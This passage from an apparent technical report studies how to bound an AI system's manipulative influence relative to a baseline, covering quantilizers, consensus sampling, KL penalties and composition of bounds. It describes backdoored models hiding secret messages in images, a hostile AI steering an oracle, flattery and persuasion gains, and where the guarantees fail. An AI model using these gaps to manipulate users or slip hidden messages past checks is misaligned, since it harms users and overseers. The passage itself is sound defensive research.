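On average, personalization increased the change in opinion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, so nearly all of the influence came from pursuing the aim in much the same way with everyone. However, these are averages for political opinions, and they are weak evidence about a lonely person who talks to a companion chatbot every night.

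### What a sender without the aim would say

An evaluator can easily edit an aim that a company has written into a model's instructions, but an aim acquired in training is not a separate input that can be edited. The developer has to build a second model without that aim, and this model may also differ in knowledge or style. It is also unclear what having no aim means. A model built to be helpful and one built to summarise the evidence would both be reasonable choices, but they would write different messages.

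Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies, to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn they drew 12 replies from an open model and sent the one with the highest score. This was close to a clean comparison, because the versions with and without selection had the same knowledge and instructions. The version with selection was 2.32 points more persuasive on average. In later experiments with commercial models, where they drew 20 replies, the gain was 0.80 points.

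This gives a rough idea of what a particular ε can mean in practice. A text can be selected only if at least one of the 12 draws produced it, so selection makes any reply at most 12 times as likely. Each reply therefore satisfies the one-sided bound with ε = ln 12 (about 2.5) and δ = 0, relative to the version without selection. That version was also trying to persuade people, so the 2.32 points measure the effect of trying harder to persuade, not the whole effect of trying.

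Another approach is to build a system that has no reason to influence its readers. Stuart_Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. One of the two designs in the contest was the counterfactual oracle, which earns its reward only when nobody sees its answer. In those cases, the researchers later compare the hidden answer with what happened. The oracle gains nothing from manipulating its readers, so it is a natural candidate for an informed sender without an aim.

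One drawback of the design is that its answers describe a world in which nobody read them. A less obvious weakness is that the oracle can pass on a hostile message written by someone else. One participant suggested asking the oracle to predict the message that people would most like to send back to themselves from a week later if the oracle had stayed silent, but then pointed out that a hostile AI might take over in that world and write the message. An oracle with no aims of its own would still deliver it, because it would be the correct prediction. Any informed baseline that repeats what it finds has the same weakness, because its sources can have aims of their own.

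Another entry proposed using differential privacy against such messages. The oracle would provide, say, 100 samples of the predicted message, and a hostile AI might have written ten of them. People would not read the samples, but would see only a randomized answer to a question about the whole list, such as how many messages a simple text-processing program classifies as panicked. If replacing one message changes the probability of any answer by at most 1%, then replacing ten changes it by at most about 10%, even if the hostile AI coordinates all ten.

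A second participant objected that this seemed to rule out many desirable uses of a counterfactual oracle, including all of the objector's own entries, and that counting panicked messages wasn't especially useful. The proposer replied that the method works for any question if answers become steadily less likely the further they are from the correct one, but conceded that this would completely scramble the list for someone who simply wanted to read it. The method suits questions with fewer possible answers. As an example, the proposer suggested asking for future share prices and calculating a trading strategy that would make money even if some of the prices were fake.

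A short calculation supports both of them. Suppose there are 1,000 possible messages, and each step away from the true list multiplies a list's probability by 0.99. Each message then has about a 0.1% chance of staying on the published list, which is hardly better than replacing it at random. The panic count is more informative. If the ten hostile messages may at most double the probability of any answer, ε is about 0.07 per message and the noise in the count averages about 14. People could tell 80 panicked messages from 20, but not 50 from 45. Drawing more samples would not help if a tenth of them were still hostile, because the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of samples.

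The objection applies more strongly to the oracle proposal than to the repaired rule. Nobody knows which messages the hostile AI wrote, so the oracle proposal has to limit the influence of every message equally, which removes most of the useful information. Under the repaired rule, a developer who can identify the aim as an input can limit only the aim's influence.

### How much a seller still tells a careful buyer

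The factor of 10 measures how far the seller departs from the truthful sender, not how much the patient learns from the seller. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies this question with Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics. A sender knows the facts and commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver knows the rule and draws the correct conclusions from each message.

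In their version, the facts are a string of n bits. The receiver guesses every bit and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI scores a point for each bit the receiver guesses to be 1, whether or not the guess is correct. A receiver who thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely guesses 1, as the AI prefers.

The drug example corresponds to a single bit. Suppose that a third of all drugs work. Without advice, a patient should assume that a drug doesn't work, and will be right two thirds of the time. The seller's best rule is to endorse every working drug and half of the useless ones. Half of the endorsed drugs then work, which is just enough to persuade the patient to take them. The patient now takes two thirds of all drugs instead of none. They are right about the third that the seller doesn't endorse and about half of the rest, so they are still right two thirds of the time.

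Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the bits are independent, a receiver gains nothing from an AI that pursues its own aim perfectly, however many bits there are. If the bits are related, the receiver can gain something, but its score with the AI's advice is at most (n + R₀)/2, where R₀ is its expected score from background knowledge alone. A receiver who knew every bit would score n, so the advice closes at most half the gap between R₀ and n. Since R₀ is at least n/2, advice can multiply the receiver's score by at most 3/2.

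The proof balances the two scores against each other:

1. When the receiver wrongly guesses 1, the AI gains a point and the receiver loses one. Counting all the cases shows that the two expected scores add up to at most n + P, where P is the expected number of 1s in the facts. Whatever the AI can secure for itself therefore limits what is left for the receiver.
2. The AI can always use a decoy. It draws a second string at random from the same distribution as the real one and shows the receiver both, without saying which is real. The receiver then guesses 1 wherever either string has a 1. This earns the AI at least (C + P)/2, where C is the most it could hope for if it could deal with each bit separately.
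3. The AI's best rule does at least as well as the decoy, so the receiver gets at most n + P − (C + P)/2. The receiver's score without advice works out as n + P − C. Substituting R₀ for this expression gives (n + R₀)/2.

The gain can be substantial. In an example with six bits, only six combinations are possible, and five of the bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1. The receiver expects 3.1 correct guesses without advice and 3.9 with the AI's best rule, a ratio of about 1.26. If the AI could treat each bit separately, it could get the receiver to guess 1 for 5.8 bits on average. Because the bits are linked, it gets only 5, and the receiver gains the other 0.8 as correct guesses. One of the AI's messages narrows the possibilities to two strings that agree on the first four bits, so the receiver learns those four exactly. The largest possible ratio is between 1.26 and 1.5, but its exact value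 is not yet known. Yachbes and Tardos show that the gain is correspondingly small when the bits are close to independent.

These results limit how much a receiver can benefit but don't guarantee any benefit. A receiver who understands the AI's rule will do no worse on average than with silence, because they can always ignore the message. The seller would therefore pass a test based only on whether patients judge drugs as accurately as they would without advice. The seller would fail a comparison with an informed baseline, because a truthful sender rarely endorses useless drugs.

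The model also generously assumes that patients don't trust every endorsement. If they did, the seller could endorse every drug, and patients would be right only a third of the time, half as often as with no advice.

### What a limit on total influence would remove

A developer who cannot construct an informed baseline might settle for limiting how far messages move people compared with no persuasive conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues measured influence this way, and their results give an idea of what such a limit would block.

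The models received one of eight randomly assigned sets of instructions. The most effective, which was to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories, are established techniques, but both did worse than the basic instruction. A limit of 9 points on the average effect would therefore have blocked the models that argued from evidence and allowed those that used moral reframing or deep canvassing.

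The researchers also counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.76 and a wide 95% interval (0.05 to 0.99). Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so some of this association may reflect other features of a fact-filled style, such as sounding like an expert.

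A limit would not remove only the truth, because the most persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, the fact-checking model rated 81% of claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had instructions to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, and the share of accurate ones fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive choices of model, training and instructions:

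| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

The most persuasive conditions added about 11 accurate claims and 6 inaccurate ones to each conversation. A limit that brought these models back to the average would therefore remove nearly two accurate claims for every inaccurate one.

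The evidence suggests that the inaccurate claims did not do the persuading. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it did not become significantly more persuasive. After accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no evidence that inaccurate claims were associated with greater persuasion. These results seem to conflict with the experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a truth rule cut the increase in conspiracy beliefs by more than half. The difference may be due to the topics, since a model can find plenty of true facts to support either side of a dispute about taxes but few good ones to support a false conspiracy theory.

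A limit on total influence would also penalize the use of conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, but tutors and doctors have good reasons to prefer conversation.

The repaired rule would classify these systems differently. Each model in the experiments argued for an assigned position. If the researchers had assigned it the opposite position on the same issue, it would probably have chosen mostly different facts, so the two sets of messages would have overlapped little. Nearly all of these conversations would therefore fail at any small ε, including those in which every claim was accurate. A model that set out 25 accurate facts from both sides could pass, provided it would have chosen much the same facts whatever position its owner preferred, even if it changed more minds than any model in the experiments.

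## Building a system that stays close to a baseline

To be more useful than its baseline, a system has to use some of the allowed ε. Several algorithms do this while guaranteeing that no message becomes too much more likely than it was under the baseline. Researchers designed them to prevent reckless shortcuts, copyright infringement and hidden messages, so they need some adapting to prevent manipulation.

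### Choosing from the baseline's best replies

In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a safer way to build AI agents that pursue a goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. If such an agent searches for the single best action, it may find one that makes money by causing a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by how well they serve the goal, then picks at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might reflect how likely a person is to take each action.

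For messages, the base distribution is B, and the goal might be a high rating from users. With q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the top-rated tenth of B's replies. Each of those replies becomes ten times as likely as under B, and the system never sends the others. M therefore satisfies the one-sided bound with δ = 0 and ε = ln(1/q), or about 2.3. Suppose one in 10,000 of B's replies flatters the user into a foolish investment, and users rate this reply above all others. A system that picked the top-rated reply would send it every time, while the quantilizer sends it once in 1,000 replies.

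Taylor proved that the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base distribution, and that no other strategy with this protection serves the goal better. If no message may become more than ten times as likely, the best policy raises the probability of each message to that limit, starting with the top-rated, until the probabilities add up to one. Sending the best of several replies drawn from B, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with 12, has a similar effect.

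The base distribution also limits indirect routes to the goal. An agent designed only to reach a good enough result might do so by building a second, unrestrained AI. A quantilizer will rarely do this if the base distribution gives that action a very low probability. Likewise, M will rarely refer a user to a less scrupulous chatbot if B almost never does.

However, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 drops 90% of B's replies, which could include every warning that users dislike, so it fails the two-sided form of the bound. MIRI also warns that the method depends strongly on the choice of base distribution and works poorly when the same situation repeats.

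### Sampling where two models agree

A quantilizer needs a baseline that the developer trusts. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) presents an algorithm for a developer who has two models and knows only that any given fault is absent from at least one of them.

To prove copyright infringement in the United States, a plaintiff must show that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it. Vyas and colleagues therefore compare a model with a "safe" model that never had access to the work. They call a model k-near access-free if, for every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of the safe model's. In the strictest version, no output may be more than 2^k times as likely as under the safe model. This is the one-sided bound with δ = 0 and ε = k ln 2, except that each protected work has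 its own baseline.

Training a separate safe model for every work would take far too much computation. A developer can instead split the training data into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half. For any work, one of the two models was trained without it, so it is safe for that work. A policy that stays close to both models is therefore close to a safe one for every work.

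The algorithm gives each message the smaller of its two probabilities, then scales up the results so that they total 1:

| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller probability | Output policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller probabilities add up to 0.9, so the algorithm divides each of them by 0.9. No message is then more than 1/0.9 (about 1.11) times as likely as it was under either model. In bits, this limit is log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.105. Messages C and D now have probability zero because only one model would send each of them.

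No policy can stay closer to both models in the one-sided form. A policy's probabilities must add up to 1, while the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each message add up to 0.9, so the policy must give at least one message a probability at least 1/0.9 times the smaller one. In the earlier example of surgery and physiotherapy, the smaller probabilities add up to 0.4, which is why ε could not go below ln 2.5. If there is no message that both models could produce, no policy can satisfy the bound for any finite ε.

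To use this method against manipulation, a developer could train two models on ratings from two separate groups of people. If only one group rewards guilt-tripping, only one model should learn it, and the combined policy will drop it. This works even when that model guilt-trips often. Vyas and colleagues describe two models that each reproduce a different protected text half the time and otherwise behave identically. The combined policy never produces either text, and it diverges from each model by only one bit. But the guarantee covers one prompt at a time and can fail over many.

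### Why copyright can tolerate a larger ε

Calculating the smaller probability for every possible text or image is impractical, so Vyas and colleagues also offer a version based on rejection. The system draws an output from a model trained on all the data. It accepts the output if that model's probability for it is at most 2^k times the probability under each of the two half-data models, and otherwise draws again. If the system accepts a share ν of its draws, its log-probability for any output exceeds that of either half-data model by at most k + log₂(1/ν) bits.

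They tested this version on a generator of small images whose training set contained many copies of two particular pictures. With k = 500, the algorithm rejected about 3.5% of outputs, and none of the 2,000 images it produced copied either picture. The formal guarantee still allows an image to be about 2^501 times as likely as under a model trained without it. That may be acceptable for copyright, because the researchers estimate that such a model would produce a given image by chance with a probability of only about 2^−7680.

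Manipulation has no such margin, because many different messages can manipulate someone, whereas copyright protects a particular long text or image. If 1% of an honest model's replies happen to be manipulative, an allowance of 7 bits lets a system send only manipulative replies.

The same problem appears in long replies. Vyas and colleagues applied the rule of the smaller probability to each token (a word or part of a word) written by two language models with 350 million parameters. The combined model predicted text slightly better than either original, and the guarantee loosened by an average of 0.228 bits per token. At that rate, it loosens by about 46 bits over a reply of 200 tokens, so the reply could be some 50 trillion times as likely as under one of the two models. An exact copy of a protected passage of that length would still be extremely unlikely, but the guarantee is worthless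 as a limit on manipulation. The loosening per token was more than twice as large for models with 125 million parameters, and both sizes are tiny by current standards, so it may continue to fall in larger models.

### Penalties that limit only the average

Developers already try to keep language models close to a reference during reinforcement learning, commonly by rewarding a model for good replies and penalising it for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here, that is the logarithm of the ratio of a message's probability under M to its probability under B, averaged over the messages M sends.

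KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a disastrous message becomes much more likely. Suppose B sends a certain ruinous message with probability one in a trillion, while M sends it once in 1,000 replies and otherwise copies B. The message is a billion times as likely under M, but it adds only about 0.02 to the KL divergence because M sends it so seldom. A worst-case bound with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0 would let its probability rise by only 2%.

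The penalty does impose a worst-case limit if scores are bounded and training finds the exact optimum. In that case, M multiplies each message's baseline probability by e^(score/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If scores are between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a message can become up to e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. Real training doesn't reach the optimum exactly, so developers can't rely even on this limit.

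A KL limit constrains only the average of the logarithm of the ratio. Vyas and colleagues show that it also implies a bound on every outcome, with a small δ, if the logarithm is almost always close to its average for the messages M sends. The ruinous message breaks this condition because its ratio is very different from those of the other messages.

When a penalty keeps a model close to several references, one reference can still make a phrase more likely even if the others don't. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) studies such a penalty with two references. Suppose one reference makes a phrase 100 times as likely as the original model did, while the other leaves it unchanged. The policy with the smallest penalty makes the phrase either about 50 times or at least 10 times as likely, depending on the direction of the KL penalty. The smaller-probability rule would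 start from the unchanged value, so one reference could not introduce the phrase on its own.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) controls the average while the system is writing, instead of during training. The system combines a strong model that may reproduce protected texts with a weaker one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. For each token, it takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, choosing the weights so that the KL divergence from the weaker model stays within a budget. It carries any unused budget over to later tokens, and the budgets add up to a guaranteed limit for the whole text. The system starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks like something the strong model has memorised.

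The method eliminated up to 75% of the difference in copying between the strong and safe models, while keeping fluency and factual accuracy near the strong model's. With a strong model of 70 billion parameters and a safe one of 1.8 billion, it took about 1.1 times as long as running the strong model alone. According to He and colleagues, the method applies wherever a trusted reference exists, which could include a small model that a developer trusts not to manipulate. Their main guarantee limits an average, so it can still allow some large ratios, but they also prove a version that limits the largest ratio.

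### Consensus among several models

Some dangers are impossible to find by inspecting a message. A model can hide a secret in an ordinary-looking image, or a security flaw in a long program, so that no reader can detect it. Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling for such cases. The developer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm then makes up to R attempts to produce a reply:

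1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a reply from it.
2. It calculates how likely each of the k models was to give that reply.
3. It divides the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k, and accepts the reply with the resulting probability.
4. If it rejects the reply, it tries again. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models, of which two are safe. If all three give a reply the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If the probabilities are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.004, the algorithm accepts the reply half the time. If only one model would ever give the reply, the algorithm never accepts it.

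Kalai and colleagues prove that for any set of unsafe replies, the probability of sending a reply from the set is at most R times the set's average probability under the s safest models. In a single round, the probability of drawing and accepting a given reply is the average of its s smallest probabilities under the models. That average cannot exceed the reply's average probability under any group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over the replies in the set and over the rounds gives the bound.

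The theorem covers every unsafe set, and the messages that lead a particular reader to disaster form such a set, so the theorem covers every human model. Kalai and colleagues note that the result extends to any risk that varies between messages, so it also covers readers who react partly at random. In this report's terms, the algorithm satisfies the one-sided bound relative to the average of any s of the models, with ε = ln R and δ = 0, for any outcome that an abstention cannot cause.

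The guarantee adapts to the reader. Suppose one of three models frightens anxious savers into ruin 10% of the time, another does the same to lonely savers, and every other risk is 1%. If s = 2, the two safest models for either kind of saver have an average risk of 1%, so with R = 4 both kinds face a risk of at most 4%, and the developer doesn't have to find out which model is bad for whom.

Kalai and colleagues count an abstention as safe, although silence can also do harm. If the system sends a reply from a fixed baseline whenever it would otherwise abstain, the risk has an extra term equal to the probability of abstaining times the baseline's risk.

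The theorem also limits how much the unsafe models can communicate. Anyone could reproduce the algorithm's behaviour by drawing R replies from the safe models, then letting the unsafe models influence only which of them to send, if any. That leaves R + 1 options, so the unsafe models can pass on at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.3 bits when R = 4. A manipulative minority can therefore only choose among replies that the safe models might have written. Selecting among drafts can still make a system more persuasive.

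Raising the number of rounds, R, makes abstention rarer but weakens the guarantee. If each round produces an accepted reply with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. To compute Z, take the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to each possible reply, then sum these averages over all replies. Z therefore depends on how much the models overlap. If two safe models out of three overlap by 20%, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9^R. With 20 rounds, this bound is about 12%, but the guarantee allows 20 times the safest models' risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can reduce abstention without increasing the worst-case risk.

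They tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the same image model. The third used that model to hide an invented 20-digit credit card number in every picture, and a decoder could recover the number each time. The results appear below with the abstention rates the formula predicts for this set-up.

| Method | Images with a hidden number | Abstentions | Predicted abstentions |
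|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| Consensus, R = 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The experiment shows that the algorithm works as intended under very favourable conditions. The two safe sources overlapped completely, and the unsafe source always produced the same image, which the others would almost never produce. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%.

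A second experiment, which used strings of 64 random bits, is more informative about manipulation. Consensus sampling hardly suppressed messages of one or two bits hidden by the unsafe source, because the safe sources often produced the same bits by chance. It suppressed longer hidden messages much more strongly. Similarly, consensus sampling would filter out an elaborate scheme that only one model would attempt, but not the mild flattery that all the models occasionally use.

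### Getting an answer when the models disagree

Abstention is a serious problem for long texts, because even models trained the same way may rarely agree on a whole reply. Kalai and colleagues point out that the overlap between models doesn't have to shrink with every word. A writer who has used one punctuation style in the first half of a text will probably keep to it, so two models that prefer different styles may disagree only once. Overlap is also much easier to get with short answers, such as yes or no, or a chemical formula.

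*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) eliminates abstention. Its algorithm, reliable consensus sampling, stores the replies it rejects. If all R rounds fail, it considers up to s of the stored replies, choosing those with the highest acceptance probabilities, and sends the one with the most support from the models most likely to produce it. In simulations with many unsafe models, some of which colluded, average abstention fell from 75.75% to zero, and the "safe rate" rose from 12.56% to 77.42%.

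The safe rate is the share of all requests that end with a reply drawn from a safe model, so the original algorithm's abstentions don't count as safe. The same figures imply that the share of requests answered by an unsafe model nearly doubled, from about 12% to 23%, though a reply from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful. The theoretical guarantee also has a new term, (1 − Z)^R times the probability that the final choice is unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible, but with Z = 0.001 and R = 10, (1 − Z)^R is about 0.99. So when the models hardly overlap, almost all the protection depends on the final choice, and there is no proven limit on the probability that this choice is unsafe.

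Narang and colleagues look for agreement on each token instead of on the whole reply. They fine-tuned two copies of a model to end every answer with a joke, but to begin with "Eagle:" in one copy and "Topaz:" in the other. Consensus sampling of whole replies abstained on all 64 requests, because almost every reply began with a word that the other model wouldn't produce. Taking the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token kept the marker that introduces the joke in 305 of 320 replies and never produced either opening word.

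This success requires a larger ε. Suppose each model uses its own opening word 99% of the time. All other openings together then have a probability of at most 1% under either model, and scaling them up makes at least one of them at least 100 times as likely. The first token alone therefore requires an ε of at least ln 100 (about 4.6). The system has avoided abstention by making rare messages common, which would show up in the bound. Narang and colleagues then train a new model on the combined replies, which reduces the compute needed to run the system. The new model behaved similarly in their tests, but it doesn't inherit any formal limit.

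They also propose a rule that depends on how fine-tuning changed each model. If fine-tuning moved a token's probability in the same direction in every model, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise it uses the original model's probability. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned four models to recognise what users wanted, and also trained up to three of them on bad medical advice. Models trained on the combined replies recognised users' intentions 86.4% to 87.5% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the original model. They gave bad medical advice in 2.5% to 5% of replies, even when three of the four source models had learned it.

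Requiring every model to agree can also remove useful behaviour that one model never learned. When Narang and colleagues required only three out of four to agree, they recovered jokes that one model had not been taught to tell. In the medical test, however, the number of bad replies out of 80 rose from 1 to 13 to 36 as the number of badly trained models rose from one to two to three.

Another way to increase agreement is to treat differently worded messages as equivalent. When one model wrote "Joke:" and the other "Humor:", the strict rule kept either marker in only 5 of 128 replies. A version that compares the meaning of short continuations kept a marker in 111 of 128. A similar method could treat the two sentences about the museum's closing time as one message, but it would bring back the problems of measuring distance by meaning.

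A more cautious approach is to design the models so that they overlap. Kalai and colleagues suggest using a small model that is unlikely to hide anything dangerous, with larger models supplying short hints or checking its answers. For a mathematical proof, the target could be the small model's distribution restricted to valid proofs. This suits tasks whose answers a machine can check. A machine can't check advice to a worried saver in this way, and a hint from a large model could itself be manipulative.

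### Faults that models share and answers that only one would give

All the methods that combine models assume that bad behaviour varies more between models than good behaviour does. This is plausible for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in one model. It is less plausible for a jailbreak, a prompt designed to overcome a model's safety training, because some jailbreaks work on many models. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect consensus sampling to be more useful against backdoors. A single actor could also pose as several independent sources and so fake the agreement that the method relies on.

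Tests on factual questions suggest how common shared faults are. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), when four models from different families all agreed on an answer, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics problems, but only 77% and 70% of the time on two harder sets of questions, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which studies medical questions, notes that models can inherit the same error from their training data and repeat it every time. It also finds that counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong consensus answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. An evaluator could use this difference to decide when to distrust agreement, though counter-evidence did not overturn most of the wrong answers.

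Models may share manipulative habits even more often than they share factual errors, because developers generally train chatbots to produce replies that people like, and people like flattery. The six models in Hewitt and colleagues' study had similar effects, which is at least consistent with this.

The opposite problem occurs when only one model is right. Suppose one of three models would warn that two of a patient's medicines interact dangerously, and the other two never would. With s = 2, consensus sampling always rejects the warning. Kalai and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a "lone genius" could also be the malicious model. Their example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers that the US standards agency NIST approved. They say it seemed the most elegant option at the time, but it contained a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

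## Long conversations and large audiences

Most of these algorithms limit the influence of one reply at a time. But a person may exchange hundreds of messages with a chatbot, and a popular chatbot sends billions. Composition is how the bounds on single messages add up over many messages.

Privacy researchers study composition because several harmless releases can together reveal a secret. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer who can see how many employees are receiving prenatal care. The number alone reveals almost nothing about any one employee, but if it rises by one on the day someone joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is pregnant.

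### How the bounds add up

Under basic composition, if each of k messages satisfies the bound with ε and δ, the whole series satisfies it with kε and kδ. This follows from multiplying probabilities. If M is at most e^0.1 times as likely as B to send each of two messages, it is at most e^0.2 times as likely to send both. For 100 messages with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the total ε is 10, so a given series can be up to about 22,000 times as likely under M as under B.

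*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that no smaller total is valid in general unless δ increases. However, the total reaches 10 only if every message in the series has the largest allowed ratio, which is rare under the two-sided bound. M sends some messages that are less likely under M than under B, and these partly cancel the others. Steinke proves that the logarithm of the ratio averages at most ε²/2 per message, which is 0.005 for ε = 0.1. Over 100 messages, the logarithms add up to at most 0.5 on average. Their sum varies around its average like a random walk, with a typical spread that grows with the square root of the number of messages.

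Advanced composition makes use of this cancellation by allowing a small extra failure probability, δ′. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, give the formula as

ε_total = kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)),

with a total δ of kδ + δ′. When ε is small, the square root dominates. For 100 messages with ε = 0.1 and δ′ of one in a million, the two terms are 1.05 and 5.26, and the total is about 6.3.

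Steinke's newer formula gives 5.8 for the same example, and the best possible value, calculated directly, is about 4.8. The gap is typical, since *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) finds that advanced composition gives totals 30–40% above the optimum. The last column below applies each total to a disaster with a 0.1% probability under the baseline.

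| Method | Total ε | Largest factor | Limit on the disaster under M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition | 10 | 22,000 | None |
| Advanced composition | 6.3 | 550 | 55% |
| Steinke's formula | 5.8 | 320 | 32% |
| Best possible | 4.8 | 120 | 12% |

None of these limits is much use. If a disaster has a 1% probability under the baseline, even the best possible limit on the total allows any probability up to 100%. To keep the combined effect of 100 messages within a factor of 2, the developer would need an ε of about 0.007 per message under basic composition or 0.013 under advanced composition. Even at the larger value, if B answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, M could be right at most 50.6% of the time.

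Real systems may stay well below the worst case. Suppose each of B's replies has a 50% chance of encouraging a user to resign from their job, and each of M's has a 55% chance, which satisfies the one-sided bound with ε = 0.1. If the user resigns when at least 60 out of 100 replies are encouraging, the probability of resigning is 2.8% under B and 18% under M, more than six times as high, though nobody would notice the difference in a single reply.

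Advanced composition requires the two-sided bound. Suppose M draws from B but discards the worst 9.5% of its replies. Every remaining reply is then about e^0.1 times as likely as before, so no decreases offset the increases, and a series of 100 such replies is about e^10 times as likely. Quantilizers and consensus sampling guarantee only the one-sided bound, so a developer who uses them must add the full ε for every message. Even with the two-sided bound, advanced composition gives a smaller total than addition only after about 35 messages in this example. According to *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026), the total can be smaller if each step also has a tight enough limit on the absolute change in any probability.

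Bounds also add up across the tokens within a reply. Vijayavallabh (2026) proves in *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* that a total budget of K gives no protection against any event whose baseline probability is at least e^−K. At the setting He and colleagues used for Anchored Decoding, a 200-token reply has a total budget of 600. The median protected passage of 50 tokens has a probability of about e^−160 under the safe model, so the guarantee allows the system to copy it every time. Vijayavallabh found that the budget was too large to rule out copying any of 758 protected passages. The method can still reduce copying in practice, but the guarantee doesn't account for that reduction.

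### A budget for each user

A developer could set an influence budget, a limit on the total ε for one user over a conversation, a month or a lifetime. Rogers and colleagues describe two tools for managing a privacy budget. A privacy filter stops an analysis before it exceeds the budget, while a privacy odometer reports how much ε the analysis has used so far.

Conversations make the accounting harder because users decide whether to continue after seeing each reply. The usual advanced composition formula requires the developer to fix the number of messages and the ε of each one in advance. Rogers and colleagues show that without this assumption, adding up the ε values actually used still gives a valid bound, but putting them into the advanced formula does not. They construct a valid filter, a rule that stops the conversation before the total exceeds a preset limit. Its bound grows at a similar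 rate to the advanced formula's, with larger constants. An odometer, which gives a running bound on the total so far, must sometimes give a slightly worse one.

When a privacy budget runs out, the curator stops answering questions. A chatbot that runs out has to send B's replies, which use no budget, because silence would also depart from a baseline that would have replied. The system built by He and colleagues already does this for individual tokens, drawing them from the safe model when it has no budget left.

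Someone who uses a chatbot for years would therefore receive little except the baseline. Vijayavallabh proves that if the KL divergence over a whole series is at most K, the expected number of steps that diverge by more than x is at most K/x. If each message is a step and K is ln 2, then on average at most 69 of 10,000 messages can diverge from the baseline by more than 0.01. A divergence of 0.01 is about the difference between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time.

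The developer must also decide how to divide the budget among messages. If the system uses it all on recipes, a user who later asks about chest pain gets the baseline's advice. Saving unused budget for important questions, as He and colleagues do for difficult tokens, would reduce this problem but would also help a manipulator. A system with a budget of 10 could copy B for 99 messages and then send one that is 22,000 times as likely as it would be under B. A developer who allows saving therefore needs a separate limit on each message.

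Selecting among complete replies uses less of the budget for long texts, because choosing one of n drafts from B adds at most ln n to the total, however long the drafts are. These amounts still add up over several replies. If the system chooses among 12 drafts each time, a budget of 10 covers only four replies. With 64 drafts, Vijayavallabh calculates that the system can send 38 replies before the total exceeds the level that protects the median copyrighted passage. For a disaster with a baseline probability of 0.1%, the upper limit on its probability stays below 100% for only one such reply.

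Budgets set by different companies also add up. Steinke points out that organisations don't need to coordinate for composition to hold. But if someone uses five chatbots, each with the same baseline and a budget of 1, the total is 5, and no single company can enforce a lower total.

### Restarting the baseline at each turn

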